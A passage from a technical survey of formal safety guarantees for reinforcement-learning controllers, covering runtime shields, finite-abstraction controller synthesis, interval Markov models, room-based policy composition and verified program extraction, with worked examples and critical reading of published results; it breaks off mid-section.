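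When disturbances affect the machine, the shield has to check every state the machine might reach. Krasowski and colleagues describe set-based reachability analysis, which moves a whole set of states forward through the model and makes the set slightly too large where it can't be exact. For most ways of representing the sets, computing time grows polynomially with the number of state variables, so the method can handle more variables than Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, but it can't represent sets of arbitrary shape.

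A shield with a fixed fallback controller can be too cautious. If the fallback is full braking, for example, the shield rejects any action after which the car could avoid a crash only by swerving. A shield based on model predictive control instead searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a safe final set and starts as close as possible to the network's proposed action. If the search fails, the shield carries out the rest of the last plan it found. This shield permits more actions than one with a fixed fallback, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. For fast machines, versions that withstand disturbances often work only with linear models. Moving obstacles are also hard to include, because the final set may change with time.

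Designers can also do the recovery check in advance. In 2020, Anderson, Verma and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, gave each fallback controller g an invariant I. With W(s, a) for the set of all states that may follow action a in state s, the shielded controller is

if W(s, π(s)) ⊆ I, execute π(s); otherwise execute g(s)

Either branch leads back into I. The shield needs to check only one step ahead, because g can take over from any state in I. Zhu and colleagues' shields for extracted programs work similarly, with invariants defined by polynomial inequalities.

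A shield that stays fixed throughout training can keep the network from trying useful actions. Anderson and colleagues therefore built REVEL, which periodically updates the shield with a new fallback controller that imitates the current network as closely as it can while remaining provably safe. REVEL verifies only this controller, which consists of linear rules for different regions of the state space, so it never has to prove anything about the network.

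REVEL performed better on four of ten simulated tasks than a version that kept its original shield, and much better on two of them. Two learning algorithms without worst-case guarantees, one of them designed for safe exploration, broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten tasks. Except on two tasks with simple rules, REVEL spent most of its time computing shields, 87 percent on average. It also needed hand-written worst-case models, and the safety requirements covered a limited period rather than all future time.

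How useful a fallback controller is depends on the state it leads to. A stopped car is safe from fixed obstacles, but another car can still hit it, so designers often settle for a weaker guarantee that does not cover unavoidable collisions caused by others.

### Sampled partitions

Hybrid systems change both continuously and abruptly. A bouncing ball, for example, moves smoothly through the air, but its velocity reverses when it hits the ground. For many hybrid systems, no algorithm can compute exactly which states may follow an action. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) return to dividing the state space into cells, but they estimate the transitions between cells by simulation.

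The main example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit it, and a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball loses between 3 and 15 percent of its speed each time it bounces off the ground. The state is unsafe if the ball is almost on the ground and moving at no more than 1 m/s.

To build the shield, the algorithm divides height and velocity into small cells. In each cell it places a grid of starting points, for example four per variable, or 16 per cell. It simulates each action from every point for 0.1 seconds and records which cells the ball ends up in. For random effects it can use the worst case, which here is the greatest loss of speed. It then solves the safety game on the cells, and at runtime the shield looks up the actions allowed in the current cell.

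A grid of points can miss a transition. If the ball could reach an unsafe cell only from a small area between the sample points, the action would count as safe in the game. Brorholt and colleagues compared their estimated transitions with 100 million random ones and found that, with small enough cells, even three points per variable captured over 99 percent of them. The missed transitions could still include one that leads to a failure, so sampling does not prove the shield safe.

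They tested the finished shields with a player that chose actions at random, because a trained one might rarely propose anything unsafe. With 900,000 cells and two points per variable, they found a run in which the ball died. With four or more points, they found none in a million episodes. That puts the failure rate below about five in a million with 99 percent confidence, but only for a player that acts at random, because a trained network could spend more time in the states where the shield has a gap.

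For a voltage converter with coarse cells, sampling two points per variable produced a shield that passed the same test. With three or four points, the algorithm found more transitions and classified even the starting state as unsafe. The two-point shield therefore existed only because the sampling had missed those transitions. It may work well in practice, but the model doesn't justify calling it safe.

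Proof is possible for the ball, but it is slow. Brorholt and colleagues also computed the transitions with JuliaReach, a tool whose results cover every state the ball might reach. With 3.6 million cells, this took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for sampling with four points per variable. With a coarser time step, it still took over 24 hours and then classed the starting state as unsafe. The shields from the two methods largely agreed, though the JuliaReach shield was slightly stricter. Sampling also produced shields for a car following another car and for an oil pump, taking up to 5 hours and 23 minutes.

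The results of adding a shield after training also differed from those in the *Snake* games. In the car-following task, the cost was the distance to the car in front, added up over time. A network trained with the shield had a cost 39 percent lower than one that received the shield only after training. Choosing replacement actions to minimise cost improved the second network by only 5 percent and raised the number of interventions by 29 percent, because the network had learned a strategy that the shield kept interrupting. How much it matters when the shield is added probably depends on how often the best unshielded strategy breaks the rules.

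### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort shields by what they do to the network's action. Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one, such as a random safe action or one from a fallback controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Masking restricts the network's choice beforehand, as a pre-shield does. If the set of actions is finite, masking only has to remove the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, they propose rescaling the network's whole action range to fit inside the safe range.

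If actions run from −30 to 30 and only those from −10 to 10 are safe, the methods give these results:

| Method | Network outputs 6 | Network outputs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, random | 6 | any value from −10 to 10 |
| Replacement, fallback | 6 | the fallback controller's action |
| Projection | 6 | 10 |
| Masking by rescaling | 2 | 5 |

Masking also changes outputs that were already safe, but the network trains with the rescaling in place and adapts to it. The simple formula needs a safe range with the same centre as the full range. If the full range were centred on 0 and the safe actions ran from −5 to 30, the formula could use only those from −5 to 5.

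Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and on a simulated drone that had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All three used the same precomputed safe set. They trained five versions of common learning algorithms, each from ten random starting points. Unshielded networks still violated the safety limits after their performance had levelled off, while the shielded ones never did. On the drone, random replacement earned a higher average reward than projection or masking, and it overrode the network less often than projection did.

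One reason may be that projection puts the machine at the edge of the safe set, where few actions are safe in the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any may be left. A random safe action is more likely to move the machine away from the edge. It also gives the learner experience of the whole safe range, whereas projection repeatedly trains it on the boundary actions.

The benchmark also gives evidence on a question Alshiekh and colleagues raised, which is what action to credit when the shield intervenes. Learners did best when they kept their own proposed action in the training data and received a penalty for each intervention. With that penalty, both replacement and projection beat the average of the unshielded networks. Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one helped projection but harmed replacement. The harm was clearest with proximal policy optimisation,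 which assumes that its training data come from the current policy, because a random substitute is often very different from the action that policy would have chosen.

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement was the easiest method to implement and that a fallback controller combined with a penalty was among the best performers. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. For discrete actions, they found masking easy to use and effective.

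That ranking is based on two tasks in which the machine only had to stay near one point. Neither involved driving round obstacles to a goal, where a random safe action could waste far more time than a small correction. The survey also includes results that differ from the ranking. In one energy-management study, a fallback controller did better than random replacement. In a driving study, the vehicle reached the goal more often with projection than with masking, though the masked network could choose between only three actions.

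Stolz and colleagues cite techniques developed since 2022, including a 2024 form of continuous masking and a 2026 method that truncates the policy's probability distribution to fit the safe actions. Their experiments with projection weaken another conclusion from the benchmark, in which networks with fewer interventions often earned more reward. In their simulation, a lighter vehicle triggered more interventions yet reached its goal about as often or more often, so counting interventions is a poor substitute for measuring how often a vehicle reaches its goal.

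### The cost of checking every action

A shield takes computing time at every step, even when it changes nothing. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in Particle World, a simulation in which an agent must move across a plane to a target without hitting obstacles. They trained over 250 networks and kept the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification tool found inputs for each that would make it behave unsafely. In a separate measurement, the networks had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 percent without a shield and zero with one.

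The shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions, but an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as with the network alone. That factor depends on the shield, which had to check 1,000 logical formulas at every step.

Verification-guided shielding switches the shield off wherever a verifier has proved the network safe. An algorithm first divides the possible inputs into regions and tests sample inputs in each. It keeps splitting regions until they look safe or it gives up and marks them as unsafe. For every region that looks safe, the verifier Marabou then tries to prove that the network acts safely on all inputs in it. If Marabou finds a counterexample, that region is also marked as unsafe.

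In Particle World this left about 60,000 unsafe regions, and searching through them at every step would have used up much of the time saved. A clustering algorithm therefore merges them into fewer, larger regions. These may include some safe inputs, on which the shield runs unnecessarily, but they still cover every unsafe input. Corsi and colleagues also tested the method on Mapless Navigation, in which a robot finds its way through an unknown arena using only its own sensors.

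| Task | Shield | Share of decisions checked | Computing time compared with the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | always on | 100% | 31 to 40 times |
| Particle World | verification-guided | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | always on | 100% | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Mapless Navigation | verification-guided | 1% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

Verification-guided shielding cut computing time by 41 to 65 percent in Particle World and by 21 to 71 percent in Mapless Navigation. For Mapless Navigation, the researchers skipped the proofs to save time and relied on the sampling step, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic. In Particle World, verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors, while computing the shield took under 3 seconds. Each proof applies to only one network, so a verification-guided shield, unlike an ordinary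 one, needs new proofs whenever the network's weights change.

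## Building a finite model and synthesising a controller from it

Controller synthesis starts with an abstraction, a finite model of the machine that includes both the goal and the unsafe set. An algorithm solves the task on this model, and refinement then turns the solution into a controller for the real machine. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) describe these steps for machines with known equations and prove what conditions the abstraction must satisfy for the guarantee to still hold after refinement.

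### Dividing a corridor into cells

Suppose a robot is in a ten-metre corridor with a wall at the far end. At each tick it can stand still, take a short step of 0.8 to 1.2 metres, or take a long step of 1.6 to 2.4 metres. The floor is uneven, so the controller can't predict the exact length of a step. The task is to reach the last two metres without hitting the wall.

The robot's position is a real number, so the algorithm divides the corridor into 20 cells of half a metre. For each cell and action, it works out everywhere the robot might end up. A long step from the cell between 6 and 6.5 metres ends somewhere between 7.6 and 8.9 metres. That range overlaps three cells, so the model includes all three as possible results.

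Computing the next states in the corridor takes only addition, but for a turning vehicle the exact set can be hard to compute. Reissig and colleagues enclose this set in a box that is guaranteed to contain it. They size the box using a growth bound, an upper limit on how far apart two nearby starting states can drift during one step, and enlarge it further to account for disturbances. They demonstrated the method on path planning for an autonomous vehicle and on an aircraft landing manoeuvre.

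### Searching backwards from the goal

The corridor is now a finite graph, and the robot has a reach-avoid task on it. Reissig and colleagues leave this step to standard algorithms. The usual one starts with the goal cells and repeatedly adds every cell from which some action is sure to lead into the set built so far. In symbols:

W₀ = the goal cells

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ together with { safe cells s : some action a has F(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ }

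As in the safety game, F(s, a) is the set of cells that may follow. The algorithm stores the action that earned each cell its place, and it stops when a round adds nothing. In the corridor it takes six rounds:

| Round | Positions added | Stored action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 10 m | none, the robot has arrived |
| 1 | 7.5 to 8 m | short step |
| 1 | 6.5 to 7.5 m | long step |
| 2 | 5 to 6.5 m | long step |
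| 3 | 3.5 to 5 m | long step |
| 4 | 2 to 3.5 m | long step |
| 5 | 0.5 to 2 m | long step |
| 6 | 0 to 0.5 m | long step |

Between 7.5 and 8 metres, a long step could take the robot through the wall to 10.4 metres, so the algorithm stores a short step. Every stored action leads to cells from an earlier round, so a robot that starts in a round-6 cell reaches the goal within six steps, however the floor affects it.

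The procedure for finding the safe region deletes cells instead of adding them. In this corridor it deletes nothing, because the robot can stand still anywhere. The backward search never stores standing still as an action, because that leads back to the same cell rather than to one added in an earlier round.

### Carrying the guarantee over to the machine

At runtime the refined controller finds the cell that contains the robot and executes the stored action. This works if the machine and the model satisfy a condition that Reissig and colleagues call a feedback refinement relation. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives a simple version for models in which each real state belongs to one cell. It has two parts:

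1. Every action that the model offers in a cell is available in every real state in that cell.
2. Whenever the machine takes such an action, the cell in which it ends up is on the model's list.

The second part, in symbols, is

cell(F(x, a)) ⊆ F̂(cell(x), a)

where F(x, a) contains the real states that may follow x, and F̂ is the model's list of next cells. The proof follows the robot one step at a time. It starts in some cell and takes the stored action, and by the second condition it arrives in a cell that the model listed. Every real run therefore traces a path through the graph. Since every path the controller allows in the graph reaches the goal safely, so does every real run.

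Earlier relations between machine and model also transferred guarantees from the model to the machine, but some required the refined controller to know the exact state and to contain the abstraction itself, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions. Under a feedback refinement relation, the controller for the model needs only an added component that converts measurements into cells. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that this arrangement works for every controller of the model only if the relation holds. Corsi and colleagues chose the same relation for their shields because it makes refinement fast enough to use at runtime.

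If the robot's sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres, it may read 7.45 metres when the robot is at 7.65. The table then prescribes a long step, which could end at 10.05 metres. Reissig and colleagues account for this error by relating each real state to every cell the sensor might report. The cell from 7 to 7.5 metres then represents real positions from 6.8 to 7.7 metres, and the algorithm rules out a long step there.

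The basic model also describes the machine only at the ticks. A fast robot could clip a thin obstacle between ticks, so the specification needs a margin to cover the whole motion.

### Controllers that a grid can miss

The method is sound, meaning that any controller it finds works on the real machine if the equations and disturbance limits are right. It isn't complete, so it may fail to find a controller even when one exists.

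In the corridor, one-metre cells are too coarse to guarantee that the robot safely leaves the cell between 7 and 8 metres. A long step from that cell might hit the wall. A short step ends between 7.8 and 9.2 metres, which overlaps the same cell, so in the model the robot could take short steps forever without leaving. The real robot would leave after at most two short steps, because together they move it at least 1.6 metres. The model doesn't record where in the cell the robot is, so it allows each step to start from the worst position.

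The search cannot add this cell, and every action from the cells before it either might end in this cell or falls short of the goal. The search therefore stops with only the goal in its set, although always taking short steps would reach the goal from anywhere else in the corridor. With half-metre cells, a short step always leaves its cell, so this problem doesn't arise. When the search fails, the engineer can't tell whether the task is impossible or the cells are too large.

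Smaller cells soon become too numerous, as with the car and the drone earlier. With 100 divisions per axis, the numbers are:

| State variables | Cells | Memory at one byte per cell | Pairs of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 kilobytes | 100 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 megabytes | 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 10²⁴ |

One byte can store a choice among 256 actions, so the finished controller for four variables would fit on a memory card. Building the model takes far more work, because the algorithm has to find the possible next cells for every action in every cell. If the disturbances are bounded, it can ignore all but a few pairs of current and next cells, but unbounded random noise forces it to consider every pair.

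### Models with ranges of probability

When engineers lack reliable equations for how a machine moves, they can train a neural network on recorded motion to predict the machine's next state. Unlike a policy, this network does not choose actions. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) uses a separate prediction network for each action and models the next state as the network's prediction plus Gaussian noise.

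Gaussian noise can push a machine any distance, though large pushes are improbable. A worst-case search would therefore reject every action, so the controller maximises the probability of success instead. This requires the probability of moving from one cell to another, which depends on the machine's position within the first cell.

Suppose a network predicts that the corridor robot moves exactly one metre, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A robot starting at 6.25 metres has a 79 percent chance of landing between 7 and 7.5 metres. If it starts at either edge of its half-metre cell, at 6 or 6.5 metres, the chance is only 49 percent. The model therefore records a range of 49 to 79 percent for this transition. A model that gives such a range for every combination of cell, action and next cell is called an interval Markov decision process.

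A real prediction network is harder to work with than "move one metre", so Adams and colleagues bound its output over each cell from above and below with linear functions. Linear functions on a box take their extreme values at its corners, so a few evaluations give a region that contains every prediction for that cell. The probability of landing in a target cell is highest when the prediction is at the point in this region nearest the target cell's centre, and lowest when it is at the farthest point. The resulting probability ranges therefore cover every point in the starting cell, unlike the sampled transitions that Brorholt and colleagues used for the bouncing ball.

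The synthesis algorithm then assumes that an adversary picks the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. Suppose an action has these possible results:

| Next cell | Range | Chance of success from there | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.70 to 0.90 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Obstacle | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Open floor | 0 to 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The adversary gives the goal as little probability as possible, the obstacle as much as possible, and open floor the remainder. The action then succeeds with probability 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.75, whereas the most favourable choice would give 0.925. The algorithm computes the worst-case probability for every action and picks the action with the highest. In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), which also builds an interval model, the adversary may choose different probabilities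 each time the same cell and action recur.

Adams and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds on a finished controller's probability of success from each starting cell. They prove that its true probability of success on the network model lies between these bounds.

### A simulated car passes an obstacle

The main experiment used a car model with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Each of the seven actions turned on a feedback controller that steered the car towards a particular heading. Under the specification, the car had to always avoid an obstacle on the road and eventually reach a region beyond it.

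The algorithm started with a very coarse grid. After each round of synthesis, it split a fixed number of cells, favouring those with a wide gap between their lower and upper success probabilities and uncertain transitions leading into them. It split each cell in the direction that the networks' linear bounds stretched it most. Cells stayed large where the outcome was already clear and became small at the corners around the obstacle.

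The algorithm certified a starting cell once its lower bound reached 95 percent. As the cells shrank, it certified more of them, including some where the earlier controller had been certain to miss the target. Those cells had lacked a good controller because the first bounds were too loose to guide the choice of actions. The process took about 36 minutes on a laptop processor, and the final grid had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution.

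A harder test had five state variables and prediction networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. It took about two hours, including an hour and a half to build the models, and ended with about 15,000 cells. A uniform grid with that many cells would have only about seven divisions per axis. For a large part of the state space, the bounds still showed that the controller would almost always or almost never succeed. Selective splitting therefore makes five variables possible, at least when much of the space needs little detail. But 15,000 cells make 225 million pairs of cells for each action. More recent work includes *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), which looks for tighter models, and *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024), which exploits the system's structure.

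The guarantee in these experiments covers the prediction networks plus the assumed noise. The ranges account for the size of the cells and the linear approximation of the networks, but not for the error in the networks' predictions of the real motion. If a network underestimates how much a car skids, a controller with a certified success rate of 95 percent on the model can succeed much less often on the road. Extending the guarantee to the real car would require a separate bound on the prediction error, which the algorithm could use to widen the ranges.

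### Policies for rooms and a planner for the building

A warehouse robot that sees through a camera and shares the floor with forklifts has too many states to represent as a grid. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025), Delgrange, Avni and colleagues use synthesis only for the small part of such a task. They assume the engineer has a map of the rooms and doors, and a simulator of each room whose internal workings may be unknown.

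Reinforcement learning trains one policy for each door, to take the robot out of the room through that door while avoiding collisions. An algorithm then synthesises a planner that picks a door whenever the robot enters a room. The networks still control the robot's movements, so this system combines the two designs. It has no shield.

To choose well, the planner needs each policy's probability of success, which nobody can calculate from a camera image and a large network. Training therefore produces a latent model along with each policy. The latent model consists of a small Markov decision process and a function that maps every real state to one of the process's states. The policy takes only the latent state as input, so the same policy can run in both the room and the model.

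Earlier methods trained a network and then extracted a model from it. Delgrange and colleagues instead alternate between improving the policy and improving the model. As a result, the model tends to group states from which the robot can expect similar outcomes, and this grouping also makes the policy easier to learn.

The planner's own model is tiny, and its size depends on the number of doors on the map, not on how complicated the rooms are. Each state records which room the robot has entered and through which door, and each action is a choice of exit. The states include the entry door because a policy for the right-hand exit may work well from one entrance and lead the robot straight into a hazard from another. The probability of reaching the next room is the success value that the latent model gives for the corresponding policy.

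These success values are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving a room after three steps has a value of 0.99³. Multiplying the values of two such rooms gives 0.99⁶, the correct discount for six steps, so the planner can treat the values as ordinary probabilities. However, they are lower than real success rates, and a guaranteed success after 100 steps has a value of 0.37.

### How much the guarantee guarantees

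The bounds on the latent model are probably approximately correct, which in learning theory means that an estimate is within a stated error with a stated confidence. Delgrange and colleagues estimate the transition loss in this way. For a given state and action, the real room and the latent model each give a probability distribution over the next latent state. The loss is the average distance between these distributions over the states that the policy visits. It ranges from 0, if the distributions always match, to 1, if they never overlap.

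The loss is estimated by running the policy in the simulator, averaging the probabilities that the latent model gave to the transitions that occurred, and subtracting that average from 1. With about 15,000 independent transitions, there is a 95 percent chance that the true loss is less than 0.01 above the estimate.

The estimate can be much too high, because it includes real randomness as well as error. If a room has two equally likely outcomes and the latent model predicts exactly that, every observed transition has a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 although the true loss is 0. This makes the published figures hard to interpret. They range from 0.48 to 0.78 for the four policies in a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in a version of the video game *Doom*.

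A further theorem turns the loss into a limit on how far the predicted value of a policy can be from its real value, starting from the initial states:

difference ≤ loss × average episode length / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the last factor multiplies the loss by 100, so even the lowest reported loss, 0.32, gives a limit above 32. Since values can differ by at most 1, the theorem is correct but doesn't narrow down the robot's chance of success in these experiments. For episodes of 100 steps, the loss would have to be below 0.0001 for the limit to exclude anything.

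The limit is looser still for the whole building than for single rooms. Each room's model comes from training runs with their own starting positions, but the planner may send the robot in through one door far more often than happened in training. The guarantee still holds if training covered all the states that the robot visits later, but the loss is multiplied by a factor. An earlier version, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), gives one formula for this factor that raises a ratio of entry probabilities to the power of the number of states. If one entry position is twice as common in use as in training, the factor is already about 10³⁰ with 100 states.

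### Experiments with moving adversaries

The experiments are therefore more informative about the method than the limits are. The grid world had nine rooms of 20 by 20 cells and 11 adversaries that moved between rooms. Some followed the walls, some chased the agent and others moved at random. In *Doom*, the agent crossed eight rooms using a single frame of the game image and its own velocity, angle and health. Adversaries pursued and attacked it, and new ones appeared about every 60 steps.

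Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies per environment, one for each direction, and reused them in all the rooms. Separate policies for each room of the nine-room grid would have meant training 36. They then added rooms and adversaries without retraining. Each result is an average over 30 runs:

| Environment | Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted value | Observed value |
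|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 9 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid world | 9 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world | 25 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid world | 25 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid world | 49 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| *Doom* | 8 | – | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| *Doom* | 8 | – | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| *Doom* | 8 | – | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

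The two value columns are discounted, so they should match each other, not the success rates. They nearly match in *Doom*, even with more than twice the original number of adversaries. In the grid world, the prediction was about twice the observed value in the first row and more than 40 times in the second. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid-world predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed value and the success rate. That is a weak test, since any prediction between 0.01 and 0.70 would have passed in the second row.

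The method compares well with ordinary reinforcement learning for completing long tasks. A single deep Q-network trained on the whole nine-room grid learned to touch the adversaries less often but struggled to reach the goal, even though it had three lives instead of the room policies' one, a time limit five times as long, and extra rewards for getting closer to the goal.

This method leaves a lot of risk. With 20 adversaries in *Doom*, 61 percent of runs failed, and nothing in the design blocks a dangerous action. Adding a shield inside the rooms isn't straightforward because, as Delgrange and colleagues point out, interfering with a trained policy might break its guarantees. The latent model describes what happens when that policy's actions go through unchanged. An engineer would have to train the policies with the shield in place and measure the loss again.

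They also compare their room-based method with CLAPS, a two-level method from 2023 that attaches a mathematical certificate to each low-level policy. The certificate gives reach-avoid guarantees on the environment's real states, without a latent model in between. CLAPS needs to know the transition probabilities in advance, whereas the room-based method needs only a simulator.

### A proposal for models that keep track of their own errors

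In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), Florent Delgrange proposes a more ambitious kind of extracted model. The paper sets out a research agenda, so it doesn't show that such models work. He writes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. In his example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model was built without data on the forklifts that drive there.

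Delgrange proposes models that update their error estimates as the robot collects data, and a verifier that marks such a route as uncertified. For unfamiliar situations, he suggests that a language model write a small model of the environment as a program. The verifier would check the program and return any counterexamples for the language model to fix. If a corridor were blocked, for instance, the language model would change the specification and rewrite the program, and the robot would use the new program to plan another route. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent. A consistent program could also be wrong about the warehouse. The verifier checks the program against the specification, so one that leaves out the forklifts could pass until the robot's observations contradict it.

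## Extracting a program from the network and comparing it with a shield

The models in the previous section describe how a machine and its surroundings behave, but engineers can also simplify the policy itself. They train a network, fit a decision tree or a short program to its actions, and then try to prove that the tree or program is safe. This is easier than proving the network safe, because a tree or short program splits the states into regions and applies a simple rule in each, which existing solvers can analyse.

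Training the small program directly often fails. Zhu and colleagues tried to learn a linear rule for a pendulum whose control action had to stay between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe rule, however they tuned the learning rates and rewards. When they trained a network first and fitted a linear rule to its actions, they quickly found one that met the limit, so the direct methods had failed even though a safe linear rule existed.

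### Imitating a network

A program fitted only to a recording of a network's actions stops imitating the network well as soon as it makes a small mistake. A car that drifts towards a wall, for example, reaches states that the network never visited, so the recording doesn't show what to do there. The DAgger algorithm (short for dataset aggregation) deals with this by running the program instead of the network. It finds what the network would have done in each state the program reached, adds those actions to the data and fits the program again.

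Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used a car-racing simulator to test how much it helps a search algorithm to collect new states by running its own programs. They gave the algorithm a sketch, which is a program with blanks for the numbers and conditions. The sketch allowed the program to switch between several PID controllers, a standard type of controller that reacts to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The algorithm found a program that could race when it collected new states, but without that step it found none that could finish a lap, even after twelve hours.

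A program can agree with the network in most states and still perform badly, because some states matter far more than others. Suppose a network steers a robot left along a corridor and through a door at the end to reach a prize. A prize almost as large is at the other end of the corridor. A program that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door but gets nothing, while one that always goes right gets nearly the full reward despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

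Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a similar example to motivate VIPER, a version of DAgger that extracts decision trees. VIPER gives each state the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here V(s) is the expected total reward when the network starts from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. For a cart balancing a pole, the weight is small while the pole is upright and large when one wrong push would make it fall. VIPER samples its training data in proportion to these weights, so more of the tree's training data comes from the critical states.

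On a version of the video game *Pong* that supplied positions and speeds instead of images, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that even VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so when an extracted tree performs poorly, another tree of the same size might still perform well.

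### What the first proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their tree would win at *Pong*, because they had no equations for the game. They wrote a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. A network played this version perfectly in 50 test games, and so did a 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from the network.

A solver then found a starting position from which the tree would lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, although it may have had others that nobody found. Imitation had therefore introduced the fault, which had not appeared in 50 perfect games. Adding one node to the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed it. After either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose.

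The safety proof for a cart with a pole was much weaker, because it covered only the first ten time steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. The tree had three nodes and performed as well as the network. The tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and earned about 4 percent less reward than the network.

Verma and colleagues' racing programs were slower than the network they imitated. On an easy track, a lap took the program 61.6 seconds and the network 54.3. On a harder one, the times were 158.9 and 109.7 seconds. But on four tracks not used in training, the network crashed every time and the programs finished every race. The programs also steered more smoothly and drove much further when sensors failed. On the easy track, with two sensors each blocked half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976.

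This result is useful to anyone worried about unfamiliar surroundings, but it comes from driving tests. Verma and colleagues proved narrower properties of the programs, for example that small changes in engine speed could not cause large changes in acceleration. They did not prove that the car would stay on the track.

Later researchers have extracted other kinds of program. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that produce editable Python code or derive programs for robot arms from demonstrations.

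### Fitting a program and proving it safe

Zhu and colleagues made the safety proof part of the extraction. For the pendulum, they started from the sketch

action = θ₁·η + θ₂·ω

where η is the angle from upright, ω is the angular velocity, and θ₁ and θ₂ are numbers to be found. The algorithm sets both to zero and runs the resulting program in simulation. At each step it subtracts the squared difference between the program's action and the network's from the program's score. If the pendulum is in an unsafe state, it subtracts a large fixed penalty instead.

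To improve the score, the algorithm picks a random direction in which to change the two numbers. It tries a small change in that direction and an equal one in the opposite direction, then adjusts the numbers towards whichever scored better. After many repetitions, it arrived at

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

If the pendulum leans right and is still falling that way, both terms are negative and the program pushes hard to the left. If it leans right but is already swinging back, the terms partly cancel and the push is weaker.

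The penalty makes unsafe programs less likely, but it proves nothing, because the algorithm only sees the states in its simulated runs. For a proof, Zhu and colleagues look for a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

1. E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state s.
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the machine from s to s′.

E is positive in every unsafe state. The machine starts where E is zero or negative, and E never increases, so the machine can't reach an unsafe state. The states with E ≤ 0 form the invariant. E works like the barrier functions described earlier, but with the signs reversed.

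For example, a cart starts within 1 metre of a marker and must stay less than 3 metres from it. Its program halves the distance x at every step. The polynomial E = x² − 4 meets all three conditions: it is at least 5 in the unsafe states, it is at most −3 in the starting states, and halving x never raises it. The invariant is therefore the set of positions within 2 metres of the marker.

For real systems, a solver has to find the polynomial's coefficients. The user sets a maximum degree, and the polynomial includes every term up to that degree. With two state variables and a maximum degree of 4, there are 15 coefficients. If two polynomials meet the conditions, so does any weighted average of the two. This makes the search a convex optimisation problem, which solvers handle efficiently.

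### Adding branches when the proof fails

The solver may fail to find a polynomial for a safe program, because the proof might require one of higher degree. So when the solver fails, the algorithm picks a starting state, halves the size of the region around it, and fits a new program that only has to work from within that region. It repeats this until a proof succeeds. If some starting states remain uncovered, it picks one of them and begins again.

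Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this on the Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a nonlinear vibrating system, whose state is a position x and a velocity y. The first program they could prove safe was 0.39x − 1.41y, but its invariant didn't cover some starting states, including x = 2.249, y = 2. The algorithm used that state to find a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together covered every starting state.

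The finished controller checks which invariant contains the current state and runs the matching program:

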